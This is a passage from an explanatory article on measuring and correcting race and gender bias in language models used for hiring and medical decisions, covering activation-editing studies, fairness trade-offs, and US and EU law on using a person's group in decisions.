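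Suppose a résumé with a White name produces the activation (6, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2, which is 1.5 too high, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × u and gives (5.1, 0.8). The same résumé with a Black name produces (3, 0). Its projection is 1.8, which is 1.9 too low, so the edit adds 1.9 × u and gives about (4.1, 1.5).

Both versions now have a projection of 3.7, but they are still 1.2 apart, down from 3.6. This gap remains because the whitening turned u away from the actual difference between the groups. LEACE avoids this by also rescaling the activations, then undoing the rescaling. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, LEACE moves both versions to (5.1, 1.4). Affine concept editing, as Karvonen and Marks define it, therefore does not guarantee equal group averages, and the evidence that it works is experimental. They kept the whitening because it reduced the damage to Gemma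 3's general abilities.

The researchers tested the edit on four open models with real résumés, using the long company prompts in which fairness instructions had failed to prevent gaps. The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in all cases and less than one point in most. It also worked when they removed the names and left membership of a college's alumni network as the only hint of race. They had computed the direction from entirely different text, so this is good evidence that it encodes more than a list of typical names.

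The edit affected the models' other behaviour to varying degrees. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before, company prompt | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

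Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias. That is plausible for Mistral but cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Raising everyone to the favoured group's rate increases the average by half the gap. The average gaps were at most 12 points, so correcting bias could add at most 6 points for race and 6 for gender. The edit apparently also made this model more lenient. Setting the projections to zero instead of the midpoint was worse, and left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

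With a midpoint, the deployer does not need to know which group the model favours. Gao and colleagues found that this group can change from one model generation to the next.

The deployer still has to choose which attributes to edit. Karvonen and Marks edited only race, as Black or White, and gender, as male or female. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones, and that alignment training shifts the internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds. Correcting that penalty would probably require a separate direction for disability.

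### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks knew that Nguyen and Tan had reported poor transfer, and deliberately computed their directions on synthetic text and tested them on real résumés. Neither study compared the two methods on the same model, so it is uncertain why their results differ.

One difference is the size of the edit. Nguyen and Tan's subspace covers almost a quarter of Gemma's dimensions, and they trained it to reproduce decisions, so it can include anything that helps predict a decision under one prompt format, whether or not it concerns race. The difference between two group averages is a single direction, and most other features of the prompt cancel out when the scenarios differ only in demographics.

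The edits also apply to different tokens. At the last token, the model is about to answer, so the activation depends heavily on how the prompt poses the question. Karvonen and Marks edit the name and every later token, and if the edit at one layer fails to remove the difference between groups, the edit at the next layer still can. Their models were also much larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters compared with 2 or 3 billion.

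Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Changes to individual decisions that cancel out do not affect a gap in interview rates, but the BiasScore counts every change. After averaging, Gemma's admission rates for the four races were within about five points of each other, but the name still changed the decision for 12% to 13% of profiles. Karvonen and Marks report only rates for the edited models, so their gaps of under one point do not show how many individual decisions still depend on the name. Nguyen and Tan's edit also did worse when measured by the gap in rates, turning a 12-point gap in favour of White over Black applicants into a 5-point gap in favour of Black applicants.

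Research from 2026 has not settled the question. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* supports the idea that it matters where in the model an edit is made. Gemma 3 12B gave equal mortgage decisions to applicants with Black and White names, although the difference between the groups' average activations grew from layer to layer. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations could reverse nearly all decisions at some middle layers but had much less effect at late layers. The effect was strong in only one racial direction, and Qwen 2.5 showed the opposite direction. An edit may therefore behave differently on different models. However, these experiments amplified the racial signal and did not test whether neutralising it transfers between prompts.

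The closest test of transfer is in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026), which uses TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables and has an architecture similar to a language model's. A race vector computed from one prediction task reduced bias on another, but unevenly. The result also depended on whether the records used to compute the vector differed only in race or also in features that a language model judged race to affect.

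Researchers have begun to apply such edits to larger language models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, but it addresses dialect bias in tasks such as sentiment classification. Larger models may also show too little hiring bias for a useful test of these edits. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although the models' internal representations still distinguished the groups.

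For now, the midpoint edit is better supported, at least for hiring prompts and models of moderate size. A deployer with a different task should measure the gap, the acceptance rate and the share of decisions that change with the name, using prompts in the format they will deploy.

### Same qualifications, same answer

If an edit removes only the indication of a person's group, two people with the same qualifications get the same answer, as the counterfactual test requires. But qualifications may differ between groups of real applicants, so the near-equal rates on Karvonen and Marks's matched résumés do not guarantee equal rates among real applicants.

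The data used to compute an edit determines which information it removes. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one encoding sex (1 for men and −1 for women) and the other encoding working hours, which the model uses to predict income. If the developer computes the direction from matched prompts that differ only in sex, the difference between the groups is (2, 0). Removing this direction leaves working hours unchanged, so if men work longer on average, they still get more high-income predictions.

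Now suppose the developer uses records of real people, among whom men score one unit higher on working hours. The difference is (2, 1), and removing it also changes the second number. Men and women now have the same average, but a man scores 0.8 lower than a woman who works the same hours. The edit therefore moves the model towards demographic parity but fails the counterfactual test.

LEACE's guarantee therefore resembles group fairness, because after the edit every linear score has the same average in each group of the data used to fit LEACE. But equal averages do not ensure equal decision rates, and the guarantee does not extend to the outputs of the language model's later layers, which are nonlinear.

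A developer could instead equalise the averages separately among people with each true label, which resembles equalized odds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that if group and label are associated, no edit can achieve both kinds of erasure and still leave a linear signal for predicting the label. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in the same way when base rates differ.

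### When the model needs the attribute

Erasing an attribute can also remove information that the task requires. He et al. studied this with chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE made linear classifiers worse at the diagnosis because the activations for "tube" and "collapsed lung" overlap. Erasing information about the tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung recovered most of that loss, but this requires both labels for every image used to fit the edit. The same problem arises with any sensitive attribute, such as demographic group, that is associated with a disease.

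Race can be just as hard to separate from clinical facts inside a language model. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. In two Gemma 2 models, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American". In clinical notes, it also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use and incarceration.

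Switching this feature off helped with the simple task of inventing a patient with cocaine abuse. The share of the smaller model's invented patients who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the share only to 64%.

When Ahsan and Wallace switched off all the race features they had found, the answers barely changed on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's actual notes. The edit slightly reduced the racial difference in two of five tests. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced it significantly in four, but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed in these tasks and entangled with clinical concepts, so a stronger edit might also remove medical knowledge. Their result is compatible with that of Karvonen and Marks, who shifted whole activations along a direction at every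 layer, but it is a reason not to assume that success in hiring carries over to medicine.

In medicine, moving every patient's representation to the midpoint between male and female along the sex direction could also hide the patient's sex when the diagnosis depends on it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) found a similar problem with other debiasing methods, which made models worse at recognising legitimate differences between groups and sometimes reversed correct answers.

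Editing at run time at least lets the deployer limit the damage, because they can apply the edit to a loan application and leave it off for a medical question while using the same copy of the model. This partly answers the objection by Anthis and colleagues that a maker would have to change a model's associations for one task without affecting others, though someone still has to decide which requests get the edit.

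Only the provider can apply the edit to a closed model, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. A provider could offer the edit as a setting, and customers could check its effect with the counterfactual test, repeating each case to allow for noise. Ul Haq and colleagues found that adding demographic cues to CVs had no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave, and changed the shortlists no more than rerunning the same CVs did. They caution that this does not prove the models are unbiased.

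## Interventions that use a person's group, and when they may

An employer who edits a model's activations to the midpoint between two groups does not need to know an applicant's sex. An employer who sets a separate threshold for each sex does. This difference matters both ethically and legally, because a deployer can use the sensitive attribute for three purposes:

- to measure disparity, which requires the group of each person in a test sample
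- to fit a correction before the system goes into use, which requires the group of each person in a training sample
- to decide a case, which requires the group of the person concerned

Every intervention needs the measurement, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it worked. The other two uses vary:

| Intervention | Uses group to fit the intervention | Uses the person's group to decide |
|---|---|---|
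| Instruction to ignore sex | No | No, if the model complies |
| Fairness regularisation | Yes | No |
| Correction added to the score | Yes | No |
| Midpoint edit of activations | Yes, on synthetic prompts | Only as the model encodes it |
| Fair classifier on a model's answers | Yes | A guess |
| Separate threshold for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Examples chosen by the applicant's sex | Yes | Yes |
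| Instruction to favour women slightly | Yes, to choose the wording | Yes |
| Revision of a batch of answers | No | Yes |

A rule can leave out a person's sex and still treat men and women differently on average. The additive correction of Ţifrea and colleagues did this by using marital status and family relationship. An employer could also add points for a career break, knowing that most who benefit are women.

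### Two views of a hiring screen

People who favour group-blind decisions believe that everyone has a right to be judged on their own record. President Trump makes this case in his executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025), which calls for treating people "as individuals, not components of a particular race or group". He also argues that employers who are liable for unequal outcomes will balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, and will give up tests that match people to suitable jobs.

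*Fairness through Difference Awareness* makes the opposing case from history. It warns that if a rule ignores group, people may attribute disparities to innate differences when the real cause is an unfair starting point. As guidance, it suggests the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

A hypothetical hiring screen sorts 100 applicants from each of two groups into high and low scorers. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would do the job well. The employer interviews only the high scorers.

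| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60 | 30 |
| High scorers who would do the job well | 36 | 18 |
| Low scorers | 40 | 70 |
| Low scorers who would do the job well | 16 | 28 |
| Share of good workers who get an interview | 69% | 39% |

The score means the same for both groups, yet good workers from group 1 are much less likely to get an interview. To give good workers from both groups the same chance, the employer would have to interview about 35 of the low scorers from group 1 and none of the low scorers from group 0. The share of interviewees who would do the job well would fall from 60% to 54%.

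Both sides can accept these numbers but disagree about whom to compare. Supporters of the adjustment compare good workers across groups, while opponents compare two low scorers who are equally likely to succeed but whose groups determine which one gets an interview.

This dispute arose over the General Aptitude Test Battery, whose scores the US Department of Labor adjusted within racial groups. In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the adjustment was scientifically justified because the test's errors fall more heavily on minority workers. Congress banned the practice in 1991 with almost no opposition.

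A more accurate test would narrow the gap without requiring either side to compromise. If 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers would do the job well, 93% of good workers in one group and 79% in the other would get an interview, a gap of 14 points instead of 30.

### A medical risk score

In medicine, a patient's group can supply information missing from their record. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* cites 2024 research by Zink and others, who studied uneven data quality and found that models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

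Suppose a clinic estimates cancer risk from family history. The risk is 12% for people with a family history and 2% for everyone else. In two groups of equal size, 20 of every 100 people have such a history, but doctors have recorded every history in group 0 and only half in group 1. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is 2% in group 0 and 3.1% in group 1. A group-blind score gives them all 2.6%. If the clinic offers screening at 3% or above, none of them qualify under the group-blind score, but those in group 1 qualify under a group-aware score.

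The argument for using a person's group is stronger here than in the hiring example. Knowing a patient's group makes the clinic's estimate more accurate, whereas knowing an applicant's group did not help the employer judge their prospects once it had the score. Screening one patient also need not prevent another from being screened, while interviews are usually limited.

A supporter of group-blind decisions could reply that the clinic should ask everyone again about their family history. That would be more precise than adjusting by group, since 80 of the 90 people in group 1 with no recorded history really have none. The group adjustment would also become wrong once the records improved. But until then, a clinic that hides race from the model will miss people at higher risk.

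### Letting a model guess the group

Xian and colleagues' fair classifier falls between the two positions because it uses the language model's prediction of each person's group. Applicants may have left out their religion or ethnicity on purpose. The model predicts these from details such as languages or hobbies, which is close to stereotyping.

The guesses can also be unfair to people who are atypical of their group. In the earlier example, the thresholds for a favourable prediction were 0.65 for men and 0.20 for women. If the model estimates a 90% chance that a woman is female, her threshold is about 0.25. If it estimates only a 38% chance for another woman, perhaps because she works in a male-dominated trade, her threshold is 0.48. When both have an estimated 0.4 chance of a high income, only the first gets the favourable prediction.

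The best defence of guessing a person's group is that the information is often there anyway, as it was in the occupation scores on Bias in Bios. Asking about sex at least gives the deployer a way to correct for it.

Guessing a person's group is easier to justify for measurement than for decisions. A deployer can guess each applicant's group, compute the rates for each group and delete the guesses without affecting anyone's application. The deployer still has to check the guesses for some people whose group is known, because wrong guesses can create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one.

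### Difference awareness

Some deployers might hope to let the model judge when group is relevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* tests this ability with eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as when American law lets a synagogue consider religion in hiring. The other four concern values, such as whether to try to recruit more Black Americans into an occupation.

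The study uses two measures:

- DiffAware is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model chooses the right group.
- CtxtAware is the number of those correct choices divided by the same number plus all the cases in which the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike.

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always distinguishes between them, and chooses the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

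The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Four debiasing prompts, tested on three of the larger models, lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. One of these prompts, from Tamkin and colleagues, warned that the law forbids considering protected characteristics, and it had worked well on Claude 2.0's decisions. Prompts that encouraged distinctions between groups raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

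A low score on the benchmarks about values may reflect a different view of fairness rather than a missing ability. For example, if Black Americans are underrepresented in an occupation, the answer scored as correct is to make an extra effort to recruit them. Someone who agrees with President Trump's order would reject that answer on principle. The researchers acknowledge that people can contest these values, and they advise against averaging the benchmarks.

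In an October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that models can draw these distinctions but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models label each question as calling for equal or different treatment before answering it. On the four benchmarks about values, this method got the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with alternatives that included prompts with two worked examples from the same benchmark.

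They also examined the activations of seven open models answering without the extra step. In six of them, the neurons associated with equal treatment were more active than those associated with different treatment on over 70% of questions.

These results support the claim that models can distinguish between groups, but they are weak evidence that models can identify when they should. Half of the questions called for different treatment, yet Llama 3 8B labeled at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark as calling for it. Kimi K2.6 did so for 98.9% of the questions about harmful phrases and 0.05% of those about cultural appropriation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' labels with correct ones and with deliberately wrong ones, the final answers on two of the four benchmarks were about equally good either way. Deployers therefore have to decide for themselves whether a model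 should take a person's group into account.

### Adjusted test scores in the United States

American employers have less freedom than clinics to decide whether to use a person's group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, as codified in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids them to change applicants' scores on employment-related tests, set different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring and promotion, and has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group. If a résumé screen counts as an employment-related test, separate thresholds for men and women are illegal, even if they equalise errors.

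The ban does not cover loans or medical care. Lenders still cannot simply set a separate threshold for each sex, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by sex or race in lending.

The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) read the ban on adjusted scores narrowly, concluding that it did not stop the state from using "expanded certification", which puts additional candidates forward for a job. The opinion relies partly on a remark by Senator Edward Kennedy that a cutoff score is the minimum needed to be considered. On this reading, an employer might add candidates to a shortlist without changing anyone's score. But the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995) also makes it illegal to refuse to hire someone because of race or sex.

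Courts have not yet tested how these rules apply to a prompted model. An instruction to give women the positive label 3% more often than men has much the same effect as a lower cutoff for women, so a court could well treat it as one. If the examples in the prompt are chosen by the applicant's sex, an employer could argue that the model produced only one score and nobody adjusted it. That argument would not address the general ban, because a man with the same record as a woman would have received a different prompt. The midpoint edit is harder to classify because it changes the model's output according to race to make race irrelevant.

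A correction made during training is probably easier to defend in court than one applied to the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Court accepted, however, that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone while they are designing it. Training a classifier with a fairness penalty resembles designing a test more than changing its results. But the case did not involve an algorithm, and an employer who penalises racial disparity when training a classifier has still used race deliberately.

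### Disparate impact in 2026

An employer who leaves a disparity alone also takes a legal risk. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. According to the *Questions & Answers* on the federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, the employer must validate such a practice or otherwise justify it under federal law. The guidelines also contain the four-fifths rule.

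The federal government has largely turned against this doctrine. In his order, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), on the blog Religion Clause, quotes the office's view that unequal effects should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. In October, the EEOC's proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

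The statute remains in force. The opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review explains in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and it does not bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate-impact law still protects applicants against unfair AI screens. Employers can therefore still be sued over a screen's unequal results, and they can also be sued for using each applicant's group to correct those results.

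Measuring disparity remains legal, but outsiders may soon have less data. The EEOC voted in July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which employers list their workforce demographics, and then invited public comment. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) opposes the change because discrimination is easier to deny without such records.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the European Union, the first obstacle is often obtaining data on a person's group. Data-protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex is not a special category, so these restrictions do not apply to a correction between men and women.

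The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other systems. The recitals of the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explain that deployers' actions and systems outside the high-risk category can also cause bias. Deployers may rely on the exception only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination.

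Processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed a test of mere necessity, which Parliament and the Council tightened, according to Cuatrecasas, a law firm, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects privacy, for example through pseudonyms.
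- It secures the data and allows only authorised people to use them.
- It does not let other parties receive or access the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 4a already applies, but it does not require deployers to look for bias. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to do so from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

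These conditions are easier to meet with a correction fitted in advance than with one that uses a person's group in every decision. A developer can fit the correction and then delete the data, whereas group-specific thresholds require each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The first condition also favours methods that work with synthetic data, such as counterfactual tests on fictional applicants.

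The ban on access by other parties could be a problem for anyone using a closed model, because a prompt that states an applicant's ethnicity goes to the vendor. It is unclear from the article whether a vendor that processes data only on the deployer's behalf counts as another party.

Article 4a does not mention groups that a model has guessed. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, belongs to the special categories. A model's guess about an applicant's religion may therefore need the same protection as a stated religion, though that case did not concern probabilities from a language model.

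An employer with permission to process the data may still not be free to use them in a decision. Article 4a concerns data protection, while separate EU directives prohibit direct discrimination by ethnic origin or sex and leave limited room for positive action. An employer who lowers the threshold for one ethnic group would also have to justify that under equality law.
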